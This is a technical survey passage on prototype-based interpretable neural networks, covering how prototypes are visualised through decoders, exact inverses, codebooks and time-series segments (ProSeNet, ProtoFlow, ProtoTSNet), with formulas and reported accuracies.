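Removing what people dislike can reduce accuracy. Elhadri and colleagues warn that this happens when the features a network has learned don't match human intuition. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations* (2023) describes a method that learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of explanations, then changes the prototypes to increase that reward. The network then needs further training to restore its accuracy.

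Donnelly and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet to classify skin lesions and judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them with Proto-RSet raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet displayed a warning against removing the tenth, which also seemed to focus on the wrong thing. When they removed it anyway and repeated the other nine removals, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

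The warning was correct about accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the prototype was medically sound. The prototype may have responded to a real sign of disease that non-experts didn't recognise, or its box may have been in the wrong place. It may also have responded to a quirk of the dataset that helps on the test images but would fail in another clinic. In that case, the user would be right to remove it and accept the lower score.

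## Can latent prototypes be decoded or otherwise made visible?

Researchers have also tried to turn the prototype vector itself into an image, rather than representing it with a crop from a training photograph. The oldest way is to train a decoder, a network that maps points in latent space back to images.

### Drawing prototypes with a decoder

Li and colleagues built their 2017 network around an autoencoder, which pairs an encoder that compresses an input with a decoder trained to reconstruct it. For handwritten digits, the encoder turns an image's 784 pixels into 40 numbers between 0 and 1, and the decoder turns 40 such numbers back into 784 pixels. The network's 15 prototypes, each standing for a whole digit, are points in the same 40-dimensional space, so the decoder can turn them into images too.

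The last layer multiplies the squared distances by learned weights, without first converting them into similarities. A large distance from a prototype should count against that prototype's class, so the weight between the two is usually strongly negative. For example, the prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the class "0", so an image's score for "0" falls sharply as its distance from this prototype grows.

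The training loss has four terms:

$$E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2$$

$E$ is the cross-entropy, and $R$ is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the pixels of an image and those of its reconstruction. The other two terms tie the $m$ prototypes $p_j$ to the $n$ encoded training images $f(x_i)$, and the images to the prototypes:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \min_{i}\ \lVert p_j - f(x_i)\rVert^2$$

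$$R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j}\ \lVert f(x_i) - p_j\rVert^2$$

Minimising $R_1$ brings every prototype close to at least one training image. Minimising $R_2$ brings every training image close to at least one prototype, which tends to spread the prototypes out over the data.

$R_1$ is useful because the decoder is continuous, so points that are close enough in latent space produce similar pictures. For example, the decoder is trained to reconstruct a handwritten 6 from its encoding, so a prototype very close to that encoding should produce nearly the same picture. Without $R_1$, the prototype could end up in an empty region of latent space, where the decoder hasn't been trained. However, continuity doesn't determine how close the prototype must be, because a continuous function can still change steeply.

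Li and colleagues tested both terms on computer-generated pictures of cars seen from 11 angles, with the task of naming the angle. Without $R_1$, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images. Without $R_2$, some prototypes resembled each other, and the set did not represent the full range of inputs.

ProtoPNet's cluster cost is a version of $R_2$ for latent patches and prototypes of the correct class, and its projection step serves the same purpose as $R_1$ by reducing each prototype's distance from a training example to zero.

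On the MNIST digits, the network reached 99.22% accuracy, compared with 99.23% for a plain convolutional network and 99.24% for a version with the decoder but no prototype layer. These differences amount to only one or two of the 10,000 test images. The decoder also reconstructed images well, with a typical error of about 0.07 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why photographs are harder

Chen and colleagues left the decoder out of ProtoPNet because it failed to produce realistic prototypes from natural photographs. They add that leaving it out made training easier, which led to better explanations and higher accuracy. A decoder needs latent vectors that describe the whole picture, including background such as branches and sky, whereas a bird classifier needs only the features that distinguish species.

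Sandoval-Segura and Lawson (2022), in *AutoProtoNet*, measured how different these two needs are. They added a decoder to the few-shot networks described earlier, in which a prototype is the average of a class's encoded examples. They tested it with five classes and five examples of each. On one set of small photographs, accuracy was 70.6% with the decoder and 70.2% without it. On another, it was 80.2% with the decoder and 80.3% without it. But when they trained the encoder only to reconstruct images, accuracy fell to 36.8% on the first set and 46.1% on the second, compared with 20% for guessing. Features good enough for rough reconstruction are therefore poor for classification, although one network can learn to do both.

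Sandoval-Segura and Lawson found that the decoded prototypes for the smaller images (32 by 32 pixels) were generally too blurry to show whether the network had learned a class properly.

They also used the decoder to repair a prototype. The network had to recognise five household objects from one photograph of each, and they deliberately photographed the frying pan from behind. It then misclassified all ten test photographs of frying pans, for an overall accuracy of 80% on 50 images. They took a better photograph and encoded it as a vector $p$, then decoded a series of points between the old prototype $p_k$ and the new vector:

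$$(1-\alpha)\,p_k + \alpha\,p, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

A person chose the picture that looked most like a proper frying pan, and its vector became the new prototype. Accuracy rose to 98%. This shows that people can edit a prototype through its picture, but it's weak evidence that they need to, because the original photograph already showed the back of a pan and the experiment didn't test replacing that photograph.

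*Prototypes of the Mind* (2026), which uses prototypes to study the visual cortex, describes a diffusion model that reconstructs photographs from their prototype activation maps. A diffusion model turns noise into an image step by step. The researchers trained this one from scratch on images alone, because a generator trained with text could have introduced structure from language.

A similar concern applies to the generator, because a good one learns what photographs usually look like and may draw a convincing beak even when the activation maps contain no information about the beak. Blurry pictures at least show that information is missing. This model also reconstructs a photograph from all of its activation maps together, which is a different task from drawing a single prototype.

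### What a decoded picture proves

The classifier uses the prototype vector, not the picture decoded from it. A decoder trained to reproduce pixels can produce a plausible image of one digit from a vector that the classifier treats as evidence for another.

A decoded picture can also mislead readers about which details matter. In the car experiment, all the decoded prototypes had about the same average colour, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network had found colour unimportant for judging the angle. That is probably true, but the pictures are weak evidence for it, because $R_2$ pulls each prototype towards the middle of the images nearest to it. The middle of many differently coloured cars may well have an average colour whether or not the classifier uses colour.

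A decoded picture can also leave out something the classifier depends on. Some ProtoPNets relied on traces of image compression, which hardly change the pixels. A decoder trained to minimise pixel error would probably omit these traces, because leaving them out barely increases its error.

The 2017 network already had a prototype whose appearance didn't match its role. It looks like a 2, but its weight is −2.69 for the class "2", −4.82 for "7" and −4.14 for "8". Moving an image closer to this prototype therefore raises the scores for "7" and "8" more than the score for "2". Li and colleagues suggest that the three classes share the prototype, since it would look like a 7 without its tail and like an 8 with its ends joined. That may be right, but the resemblance could also reflect the confirmation bias described earlier.

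In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) extended the 2017 design to four layers of prototypes, where each later layer receives only the distances to the previous layer's prototypes. To draw a deep prototype, they decoded it into a list of these distances, found the point in the previous latent space that fit them best, and repeated this until they reached the pixels.

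On all ten digits, the four-layer network was 98.05% accurate. Prototypes in its first layer decoded to clear digits, but those in the third and fourth layers decoded to almost indistinguishable shapes. The classifier could still use them, so a prototype can be useful even when its decoded image is unreadable.

They then copied the deepest prototypes into a network with a single prototype layer and kept them fixed while they trained everything else. Accuracy was about the same. It was also comparable when they used random vectors as the fixed prototypes, and these vectors decoded to sharp digits, presumably because training can lower $R_1$ and $R_2$ by moving the encoded images towards the prototypes as well as by moving the prototypes towards the encoded images. A clear picture therefore doesn't show that the prototype's own values contain anything learned from the data, because the encoder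 and decoder can be trained to give meaning to almost any set of points.

The main test case is a simpler task, separating zeros from all other digits. García-Cuesta and colleagues again copied four prototypes from a deep network into a single-layer one, which reached 99.83% accuracy. One of the four decodes to a clear 0. The 12 test images closest to it are all zeros, and the network classifies them all correctly. But the last layer associates this prototype mainly with the class "others" (66%).

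The decoded picture here correctly shows what kind of image lies near the vector, but we can't infer from it which class the prototype supports. The network learns the class weights without reference to how the prototypes look, so nothing in the training loss requires a prototype's appearance to match the class it supports.

García-Cuesta and colleagues describe such a prototype as a decoy that drives predictions for an unexpected class, which seems somewhat too strong. They obtained the 66% by applying a softmax to the negated weights, so the two weights differ by only $\ln(0.66/0.34)$, or about 0.66. The prototype's effect on the difference between the two totals is

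$$t_{\text{others}} - t_{0} = -0.66\,d^2$$

where $d$ is the image's distance from the prototype. A perfect match has a distance of zero, so the prototype then has no effect on the decision. It has the largest effect on distant images, which are mostly not zeros, and it pushes these towards "0". The other three prototypes have to outweigh it. The prototype works against the correct answer for most digits other than zero, but it doesn't cause the network to call a zero something else.

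This example is one prototype in a small network, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. ProtoPNet is less vulnerable because it assigns each prototype to a species in advance, takes the final vector from a photograph of that species, and starts with a positive weight between the two. García-Cuesta and colleagues recommend either adding training constraints that make a prototype's appearance agree with its function or checking for contradictions after training. For a network with few prototypes, printing the class weights next to each picture is a simple precaution.

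### An exact inverse

A decoder only approximates the reverse of the encoder. *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces ProtoFlow, a network whose backbone can run backwards. The backbone is a normalising flow, a series of many small steps that each have an exact inverse. Undoing the steps in reverse order turns any point in latent space into an image.

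A prototype in ProtoFlow is a probability distribution instead of a point. Each class has ten of them, and each is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a mean $\mu$ and a separate spread for every coordinate, which $\Sigma$ records. To classify an image $x$, the network computes its latent vector $f(x)$ and compares how probable that vector is under the prototypes of each class:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_k \pi_{y,k}\, \mathcal{N}\big(f(x);\ \mu_{y,k}, \Sigma_{y,k}\big)}{\sum_c \sum_k \pi_{c,k}\, \mathcal{N}\big(f(x);\ \mu_{c,k}, \Sigma_{c,k}\big)}$$

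Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve at $f(x)$, and $\pi_{y,k}$ is the weight of prototype $k$ within class $y$. To show a prototype, ProtoFlow draws random points from the prototype's distribution and runs them backwards through the flow, which can produce as many pictures as the viewer wants.

This has two advantages over a decoder. The inversion is exact, so the picture corresponds to the latent point, with no separately trained network that could draw it wrongly or fill in missing details. And because the classifier uses the same distribution that generates the pictures, differences among them can help show which features the prototype doesn't require, as with the patches in ProtoConcepts.

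But exact pictures are not always easy to interpret. Carmichael and colleagues trained ProtoFlow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with and without a loss that rewards consistent predictions for altered copies of an image. With this loss, the pictures made from the prototypes' means looked good, but ordinary samples looked like noise, so the researchers sampled only near the mean to get better pictures. Without it, the means were blurry and uninformative, while the samples looked like sensible members of their class. All of these pictures were exact inversions, so how a prototype looked to a viewer depended on which points the researchers chose to show.

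The geometry of high-dimensional spaces helps explain why the mean and the samples can differ so much. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. In a Gaussian distribution with that many dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, nearly all samples lie about 55 units from the mean. The mean is the most probable point, but almost no samples resemble it. Carmichael and colleagues also found that the training images lay much closer to the means in the network trained without the consistency loss, which fits with its more realistic samples.

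Invertibility also doesn't ensure that an image with a high score resembles the prototype. In one test, an image of random noise was highly probable under the prototypes, and the probability at first fell as the researchers restored pixels from a real photograph in random order. A viewer who saw only good samples from the prototypes would not expect noise to match them.

ProtoFlow's prototypes also represent whole images. To show which part of a photograph matters, Carmichael and colleagues paste small squares of the photograph, one at a time, onto the average of all training images and measure how probable each result is. They acknowledge that this method is approximate and post-hoc, so the exact inverse does not itself show where a match lies.

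Many of the prototypes were unnecessary. On CIFAR-100, removing 90% of them lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Removing prototypes makes the network easier to inspect, but the redundancy also means that a striking picture may belong to a prototype that hardly affects any prediction.

ProtoFlow's main drawback is lower accuracy on detailed photographs. On the bird dataset, it reached 50.6%, compared with 76.4% for a ProtoPNet that Carmichael and colleagues trained themselves. Part of the gap probably comes from image size, because the available flow could handle only 64 by 64 pixel images, which have about a twelfth as many pixels as ProtoPNet's input. On CIFAR-10, where all the images are small, ProtoFlow reached 91.5%, compared with the 84.9% reported for ProtoPNet.

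### Prototypes over a frozen backbone

The experiment with random vectors showed that an encoder can rearrange its latent space around whatever prototypes it is given. Two designs from 2026 prevent this by freezing the backbone, so the prototypes have to move to where the images are already embedded.

ProtoQuant, the network by Janusz and colleagues, learns a fixed list of vectors called a codebook. The algorithm assigns every latent patch $z$ of the training images to the code $c_{q(z)}$ with the most similar direction, then moves the codes to reduce

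$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z} \lVert z - c_{q(z)} \rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of patches. This closely resembles $R_2$, but only the codes can move. The classifier is trained afterwards, with the codebook fixed. It scores the codes in the same way as PIP-Net scores its prototypes, and adds up the weighted results.

The viewer sees the training patches nearest to each code. These patches only illustrate the code, as in AMP and OPAL, because it is not a copy of any of them. One code may match patches from several classes.

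ProtoQuant's scores are stable. Its accuracy fell by 1.7 points with a convolutional backbone and 0.35 with a transformer under the attack that changes only the pixels outside the highlighted box, compared with 8.2 for ProtoPNet. But its codes are not clearly more meaningful than ProtoPNet's prototypes. ProtoQuant scored 0.47 and ProtoPNet 0.46, out of a possible 1, on a measure of how consistently a prototype matches one labelled part of a bird. Freezing the backbone seems to keep the prototypes stable without making the latent space any more like human perception.

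The loss in accuracy depends on the backbone. On ImageNet, ProtoQuant lost 3.0 points with a ResNet-50 (77.9% compared with 80.9%), more than with the larger backbone mentioned earlier. Freezing the backbone sped up training, cutting the time for each pass through the bird images from 22.0 to 11.5 seconds.

*DisParQ* describes each image entirely in terms of at most 16 prototypes from a dictionary of 1,024. The network assigns each location to exactly one of the selected prototypes, so the viewer sees a map of separate regions, each shown with regions from other images that belong to the same prototype.

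A prototype for wheels would not distinguish one type of wheel from another. DisParQ therefore averages the features in each region, scales this average and the prototype to length 1, subtracts the prototype from the average, and replaces the difference with the nearest entries from a second, smaller codebook. The resulting "attribute" records how a particular wheel differs from the prototypical one.

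DisParQ also has a decoder, but its output approximates the frozen backbone's summary vector for the whole image rather than a picture. The decoder receives only the prototypes' identities, locations and attributes. A simple classifier using the reconstructed vector scored 83.2% on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for the original vector. This is good evidence that the dictionary description keeps nearly everything the classifier needs, which attractive decoded pictures would not show.

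However, much of that information is in the attributes. Removing them lowered accuracy by 12.2 points, so a user who knows only that an image contains a wheel and a window misses much of what the prediction depends on. Also, because the decoder is a small transformer, the class score is no longer a sum of separate contributions from the prototypes. To explain a prediction, DisParQ removes one prototype at a time, runs the decoder again and measures how far the score falls.

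In the user study mentioned earlier, participants could often recognise what a prototype covers. They matched DisParQ's prototypes to the correct region of a new image 69% of the time, compared with 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for a language-based dictionary. Guessing would give 25%.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | What the viewer sees | What the classifier uses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (ProtoPNet) | A crop of one training photograph | The latent patch behind that crop | Usually some accuracy; one example per prototype |
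| Decoder (Li and colleagues) | One synthetic picture of a whole input | The vector, never the picture | Unrealistic pictures for natural photographs |
| Exact inverse (ProtoFlow) | Any number of generated pictures | The distribution that generates them | Small images; much lower accuracy on birds |
| Codebook (ProtoQuant) | The training patches nearest to a code | The code, which only lies near those patches | Up to 3 points on ImageNet; long explanations without further training |
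| Dictionary (DisParQ) | Regions of real images that share a prototype | The prototype's identity, location and attribute | 0.2 points on ImageNet; no simple sum at the end |

For photographs, real patches currently seem the better choice. They are sharp without a generator, and the networks that use them are much more accurate than ProtoFlow on detailed images. But only generated pictures can show variations that don't occur in the training data, and sampling from ProtoFlow is the most principled way to produce them so far.

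A decoder is a more reasonable choice when the input is simple enough to reconstruct almost completely, as with digits, short signals or recorded movements. Even then, the viewer needs to see the class weights as well as the decoded prototype.

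## How do time-series networks show a prototype as a curve or a path?

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the voltage of a heartbeat or the position of a moving hand. Each measured quantity, or channel, has a name and a unit, so anyone can plot it against time. An electrocardiogram (ECG), for example, plots the heart's electrical activity in millivolts against seconds, and a cardiologist can read the height of a peak or the length of a pause from the curve. If the channels are horizontal and vertical positions, plotting one against the other draws the path of the movement, which shows its shape but not its speed.

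Time-series networks compare vectors in latent space, as ProtoPNet does, but show a prototype as a curve or path instead of an image crop. They differ in how they produce the curve or path and in how much of the series it covers. Most of these designs are recent or little tested. *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework* (2026) still describes prototype learning for time series as relatively underexplored.

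### Prototypes for a whole series

*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProSeNet, whose backbone is a recurrent network. A recurrent network reads a series one step at a time and updates a vector that summarises what it has read. ProSeNet uses the vector after the last step to represent the whole series. It converts the squared distance $d^2$ between this vector and each prototype into a similarity score of $e^{-d^2}$, which ranges from 0 to 1, and adds up the scores using non-negative weights.

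ProSeNet shows the user each prototype as a real recording from the training data. Every four epochs, a projection step moves each prototype to the nearest encoded training series. ProSeNet has no decoder because one would take a lot of computation to train and might not turn a prototype into a meaningful sequence.

Ming and colleagues trained ProSeNet on about 87,000 heartbeats to sort them into five groups. After they removed prototypes with small weights, 23 remained. ProSeNet's accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 98.0% for a similar recurrent network without prototypes. Averaged over the groups, ProSeNet missed fewer heartbeats (recall of 92.6% compared with 89.3%) but raised more false alarms (precision of 85.0% compared with 90.0%).

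Each prototype appears as a bold line, with the test heartbeats closest to it drawn on top as faint lines. Viewers can see where the matching heartbeats agree and where they vary, which they couldn't do with overlaid photographs. A feature that varies widely among close matches is probably not essential to the prototype.

One ECG prototype has a long flat stretch where a beat is missing, and another has a strong early contraction followed by a long pause. Both are recognised types of abnormal heartbeat, and two independent cardiologists confirmed that the prototypes were meaningful. Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *ProtoECGNet*, a later ECG study, that clinicians rated their network's projected prototypes as representative and clear. Both reviews covered only the prototypes. Davoodi and colleagues found that sensible image prototypes can still have poor matches, so the ECG matches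 would need a separate test.

Ming and colleagues tested ProSeNet's matches in a user study, using restaurant reviews instead of heartbeats. Participants read a review and chose which of three prototype reviews expressed the most similar sentiment. One was ProSeNet's closest prototype and the other two were random. ProSeNet's choice agreed with the majority on 61.8% of the questions, while individual participants agreed with the majority 66.7% of the time. These figures exclude the 13% of questions for which most people chose "none of the above". After the researchers replaced 13 prototypes and deleted 5, ProSeNet agreed with the majority about as often as individual participants did (68.2% compared with 69.8%).

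### Decoded signals and reaching movements

In *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes*, Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2019) kept the decoder and trained an autoencoder on images of the plotted recordings, as a clinician would see them. One task was to sort 15-second ECG clips from preterm infants by how far the heart rate had dropped. The ten prototypes included one in which the beats gradually slow down and one with a sudden long gap. Both belonged to the most severe class, so the network had found two forms of the condition without separate labels for them.

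Gee and colleagues added a penalty that grows as prototypes move closer together, to keep them apart. Accuracy rose from 92.1% to 93.1% on the ECG clips and from 81.4% to 82.3% on breathing recordings, though the gain on breathing recordings is well within the variation between runs.

The decoded prototypes are images of curves, so they can show several voltages at the same moment, or none. Gee and colleagues found that a few prototypes gave nearly perfect images, while using many improved accuracy but made the images noisy. They suggest replacing the image autoencoder with a network that works directly on the signal.

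In *Prototype Based Classification from Hierarchy to Fairness*, Tucker and Shah (2022) decoded prototypes as movements in space. Eight volunteers reached towards one of eight holes in a row to place a bolt, while a system recorded the position of their gloved right hand 50 times a second. The network predicted the target hole from one second of movement with 81% accuracy.

Their network, the concept subspace network, has an encoder, a decoder and prototypes, but no layer of learned weights at the end. It assigns each prototype to a class in advance and turns the distances directly into probabilities:

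$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z-p_i\rVert^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert z-p_k\rVert^2}}$$

If a class has several prototypes, the network adds up their probabilities, so a prototype close to the input always supports its own class. This rules out the mismatch that García-Cuesta and colleagues found, where a prototype that looked like a 0 was weighted mainly toward another class.

Tucker and Shah used 16 prototypes for the eight holes and drew each decoded prototype as a path in three dimensions. Prototypes for the same hole showed different ways of reaching it, including short movements close to the hole and longer loops from farther away. The plots rescale the three axes, so they show a movement's shape better than its proportions.

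The decoded path can include details that don't affect the prediction. The prototypes span a flat subspace of the latent space, which has at most 15 dimensions for 16 prototypes. If $z_{\text{proj}}$ is the part of the input's vector inside that subspace and $z_{\text{orth}}$ the part perpendicular to it, then

$$\lVert z-p_i\rVert^2 = \lVert z_{\text{proj}}-p_i\rVert^2 + \lVert z_{\text{orth}}\rVert^2$$

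The last term is the same for every prototype, so it cancels out of the probabilities. Two movements that differ only in this perpendicular part get the same prediction, even if the decoder would draw them differently.

The network's representation also contained information that a viewer would be unlikely to see in the paths. A trained network could identify, with over 60% accuracy, which of the eight volunteers was moving. To protect privacy, Tucker and Shah added prototypes for the volunteers and trained the network to keep the volunteer subspace perpendicular to the hole subspace. Accuracy on the holes fell to 41%, then rose to 55% when the network also learned to tell the left holes from the right ones. The original predictions may therefore have depended partly on each volunteer's way of moving, although the extra constraint could also have made training harder.

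### From whole series to segments

A prototype that covers a whole series doesn't show which part of the curve mattered. A cardiologist may notice the flat stretch in a heartbeat while the network relies on the peak before it. Ming and colleagues partly address this by shortening a prototype, deleting one step at a time and encoding what remains. This reduced protein prototypes from an average of 274.5 amino acids to 130.7 without a significant change in accuracy. They did not apply it to heartbeats, and deleting points from the middle of a curve would distort its timing.

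Tang, Liu and Long (2020), in *Interpretable Time-series Classification on Few-shot Samples*, show both a whole series and a segment for each class. The whole series is the training example nearest to the class's average in latent space. The segment is the piece of that example whose presence best separates the class from the others. They choose the segment after training, using a statistical test on the raw signals, so it doesn't show what the classifier compared.

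In text, a prototype can cover one sentence instead of a whole document. Hong, Baek and Wang (2020) argue in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* that a long review is hard to match with another because its tone may change several times. Their network, ProtoryNet, replaces each sentence with its most similar prototype sentence and passes the sequence of similarity scores to a recurrent network. On reviews longer than 25 words, a version with a fixed sentence encoder was more accurate than ProSeNet on five of six datasets.

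Hong and colleagues call the sequence of prototypes that a text passes through its "prototype trajectory". This is an ordered list of sentences, not a path in space. They also give each prototype a sentiment score, so a plot can show the tone rising and falling. They compute each score by feeding the prototype sentence to the network by itself, but the network's prediction for a text depends on the whole sequence. Unlike ProtoPNet's total, that prediction is not a sum of separate contributions.

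### How ProtoTSNet matches a segment

*ProtoTSNet* (Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) adapts ProtoPNet to time series with several channels. The network compares each prototype with segments of the input and can mark the best match on the plotted curve.

In a colour photograph, the red, green and blue channels usually all matter. The sensors in a machine or on a patient may have little to do with one another, and some may record only noise. ProtoTSNet therefore delays mixing the channels:

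1. It makes 32 copies of the input, each with a different random mask. If there are $d$ channels, a mask keeps $\lfloor r\,d \rfloor$ of them and sets the others to zero. For example, with ten channels and $r = 0.5$, each copy keeps five. The masks stay the same throughout training.
2. A separate small convolutional encoder processes each copy. The technical name is a grouped convolution, because the filters only combine values within the same group. Each encoder outputs one number per time step, and the output is as long as the input.
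3. A mixing layer, known as a 1×1 convolution, replaces the 32 numbers at each time step with 32 weighted sums of them. It doesn't combine different time steps.

The result is a latent series $Z$ with 32 rows and $T$ columns, one for each time step of the input. A prototype $P$ is a block of the same height and length $L$. ProtoTSNet slides it along the latent series and calculates the squared distance at every possible starting point $s$:

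$$d^2(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{32}\ \sum_{t=1}^{L} \big(Z_{j,\,s+t-1} - P_{j,t}\big)^2$$

From here on it works like ProtoPNet, with the same similarity formula, maximum and weighted sum.

Like ProtoPNet, ProtoTSNet ignores how separate matches are arranged, but the order of events within a segment matters because the formula compares the segment with the prototype step by step, in order. The segment can still occur anywhere in the series, because the formula takes the maximum over all positions.

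Because the time axis keeps its length, a match at latent steps 10 to 30 corresponds to steps 10 to 30 of the recording, and the explanation can highlight that stretch without enlarging a coarse map. The correspondence is approximate because each latent step also depends on neighbouring input steps. In an encoder with three layers of filters five steps wide, for example, each latent step depends on six input steps to either side, so the true receptive field of the match is steps 4 to 36.

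### Pretraining and the training cycle

Małkus and colleagues first train the encoders for 50 epochs as part of an autoencoder that reconstructs the input. They then discard the decoder, so unlike Gee and colleagues, they never use it to draw a prototype. For another 50 epochs, they train only the prototypes and the mixing layer, which lets the prototypes adapt to the latent space.

The network then goes through ProtoPNet's three training stages four times. Each cycle ends by projecting the prototypes and fitting the last layer, so every final prototype is the latent version of a real segment that the user can plot. The loss contains ProtoPNet's cluster and separation terms, calculated for segments, and a penalty on the size of the mixing weights.

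Małkus and colleagues compared four versions of the network on 30 datasets and ranked them by accuracy on each. The full version, a masked encoder with pretraining, had the best average rank, at 1.90. An ordinary encoder without masks ranked 2.33 without pretraining and 2.43 with it, and the masked encoder without pretraining was last, at 3.03. Only the difference between the first and last was statistically significant. Pretraining therefore helps the masked encoder, but the evidence that masking improves accuracy is weak. A better reason to use masking is that it lets users estimate the importance of each channel.

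### Which channels matter?

ProtoTSNet calculates the importance of channel $m$ from the masks and the mixing weights:

$$I_m = \sum_{j=1}^{32}\ \Big|\sum_{i=1}^{32} \delta_{im}\, w_{ij}\Big|$$

Here $\delta_{im}$ is 1 if encoder $i$ receives the channel and 0 otherwise, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from encoder $i$ to row $j$ of the latent series. The inner sum adds the weights of all encoders that receive the channel. The outer sum ignores signs, so positive and negative influences both count.

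Małkus and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three channels, one of which was irrelevant. Only the first 40 of the 100 time steps differed between the four classes. The network classified every test series correctly and gave the irrelevant channel a low importance. Each class had a 20-step prototype that included some of the informative steps, but some prototypes also extended into the random steps that followed, one of them substantially. The researchers explain that matching a small piece of the pattern was enough to distinguish the classes. A highlighted segment can therefore contain long stretches that are irrelevant to the class, even when the network is perfectly accurate.

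The formula's main limit is that it gives each channel one score for the whole network. The prototypes don't appear in the formula, so a channel's score is the same for every prototype and class. If a heart monitor's third channel matters only for one rare condition, a user looking at that condition's prototype would not learn this from the score.

The score can also overestimate a channel's importance because the channel shares encoders with important ones, and Małkus and colleagues warn that this overestimation grows as $r$ increases. Another problem, which they don't mention, arises when two encoders receive a channel and feed the same latent row with weights of 0.5 and −0.5. The inner sum is then zero, but the encoders' outputs need not cancel, because they may calculate quite different things from the channel. It seems safest to treat the scores as a rough guide to which channels the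 network ignores.

*Multi-Modal Prototype Learning for Interpretable Multivariable Time Series Classification* (Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl, 2021) avoids this limit by giving every channel its own encoder and prototypes. The network measures how similar the input is to each single-channel prototype, then compares the full list of similarities with a second set of prototypes that represent combinations. An explanation could be that the first channel resembles one curve and the second channel another.

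Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl tested their network on artificial data in which each of three channels showed one of four patterns, and each of the 64 combinations was a separate class. A fourth channel was irrelevant. The network reached 100% accuracy, and the latent space of each relevant channel separated into four clusters, one per pattern. One limitation is that the prototypes cover the whole series, so they don't mark a segment. The researchers also had to train the network's two levels separately because training them together gave poor results.

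### Hand movements drawn as paths

The clearest display of ProtoTSNet's prototypes uses Libras, a dataset of hand movements from Brazilian sign language. It has 15 classes with 24 recordings each, split equally between training and testing. Each recording contains the hand's horizontal and vertical position at 45 moments. Małkus and colleagues gave each class two prototypes and drew the whole movement as a two-dimensional path, with the prototype's segment in blue.

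One prototype marks a single arch, and the blue segment is also an arch in the four test movements that match it best. Another prototype marks a short zigzag, where the hand repeatedly reverses direction. A viewer can compare these shapes directly, without guessing whether colour or background produced the match.

The drawing is still much simpler than what the network compares. The best prototype length for Libras was half the series, or about 22 steps. The drawn segment has 22 pairs of coordinates, or 44 numbers, while the latent prototype has 32 × 22, or 704.

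The network may not process the movement as a path. With two channels and the chosen $r$ of 0.9, the masking rule keeps only $\lfloor 1.8 \rfloor = 1$ channel, so each encoder would receive either the horizontal or the vertical position. The network would combine the two only in the weighted sums of the mixing layer. The code may round differently, since the rule would keep no channels in another of the paper's settings, which has three channels and $r = 0.25$.

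A class's second prototype doesn't always add information about the class. In some classes the two prototypes cover essentially the same part of the same recording, in others they cover different parts of one recording, and in others they show entirely different movements. Prototypes can therefore repeat each other here, as they do in ProtoPNet's bird prototypes, but the plots make the repetition easy to spot.

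Małkus and colleagues also tested how much accuracy the network loses when it can't count a match against other classes. They varied the strength of the penalty on these negative weights and averaged the results over five runs:

| Strength of penalty | Negative weights remaining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | many | 88.3% |
| 0.003 | a few | 85.6% |
| 0.01 | almost none | 85.2% |

Accuracy fell by 3.1 points in total, or five or six of the 180 test movements, and nearly all of the drop came with the first increase. This loss seems acceptable for an explanation that consists almost entirely of positive matches. When all the weights to other classes are zero, a prototype can no longer count against one rival class more than another. The negative signs themselves did not make the first network more accurate, since, as in ProtoPNet, adding a constant to all of a prototype's weights would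 remove them without changing the predictions. With ten prototypes per class, accuracy was 90.1%.

Users will probably look first at the prototype with the highest similarity score, so it matters whether that prototype belongs to the correct class. In the median class, it did for 90% of the test movements. At the middle penalty, it did for at least 75% of the test movements in 13 of the 15 classes, but for only 40% in class 7 and 8% in class 2. If class 2 has 12 test movements, 8% is about one of them.

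The average over all classes was 81%, below the network's accuracy of 85.6%. If the classes are equally common in the test set, the network must have classified at least 4% of the movements correctly even though the best match came from another class. This can happen because each class's total counts both of its prototypes. For example, with weights of 1, scores of 3.0 and 2.9 for the correct class add up to more than scores of 3.5 and 1.0 for another class. Some prototypes also had positive weights for more than one class. In such cases, a user who sees only the best match would see a plausible path from the wrong class.

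### Accuracy on 30 datasets

Małkus and colleagues compared ProtoTSNet with seven other methods on the UEA archive, a standard collection of 30 datasets with several channels. The table shows each method's average rank by accuracy, where 1 would mean best on every dataset. A method ranked last on any dataset where it exceeded the available computing resources.

| Method | Explanation | Average rank | Unfinished datasets |
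|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | none | 2.73 | 4 |
| LITEMVTime | post-hoc | 3.03 | 1 |
| ProtoTSNet | built in | 3.90 | 0 |
| TapNet | none | 4.33 | 0 |
| Shapelet-based method | built in | 4.43 | 5 |
| PETSC | built in | 5.30 | 5 |
| MTEX-CNN | post-hoc | 5.73 | 0 |
| XCM | post-hoc | 6.00 | 0 |

ProtoTSNet has the best average rank of the three methods with built-in explanations, but neither its lead over the other two nor its gap behind ROCKET is statistically significant. With eight methods and 30 datasets, the paper's test requires a difference of about 1.9 in average rank.

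ProtoTSNet's lead over the shapelet-based method, which looks for short, distinctive pieces of the raw signal, also depends on the unfinished runs. On the 25 datasets where both finished, the shapelet-based method was more accurate on 13 and ProtoTSNet on 11, with one tie. Finishing every dataset is a practical advantage, but these results don't show that comparing segments in latent space makes a classifier more accurate than comparing the signals themselves.

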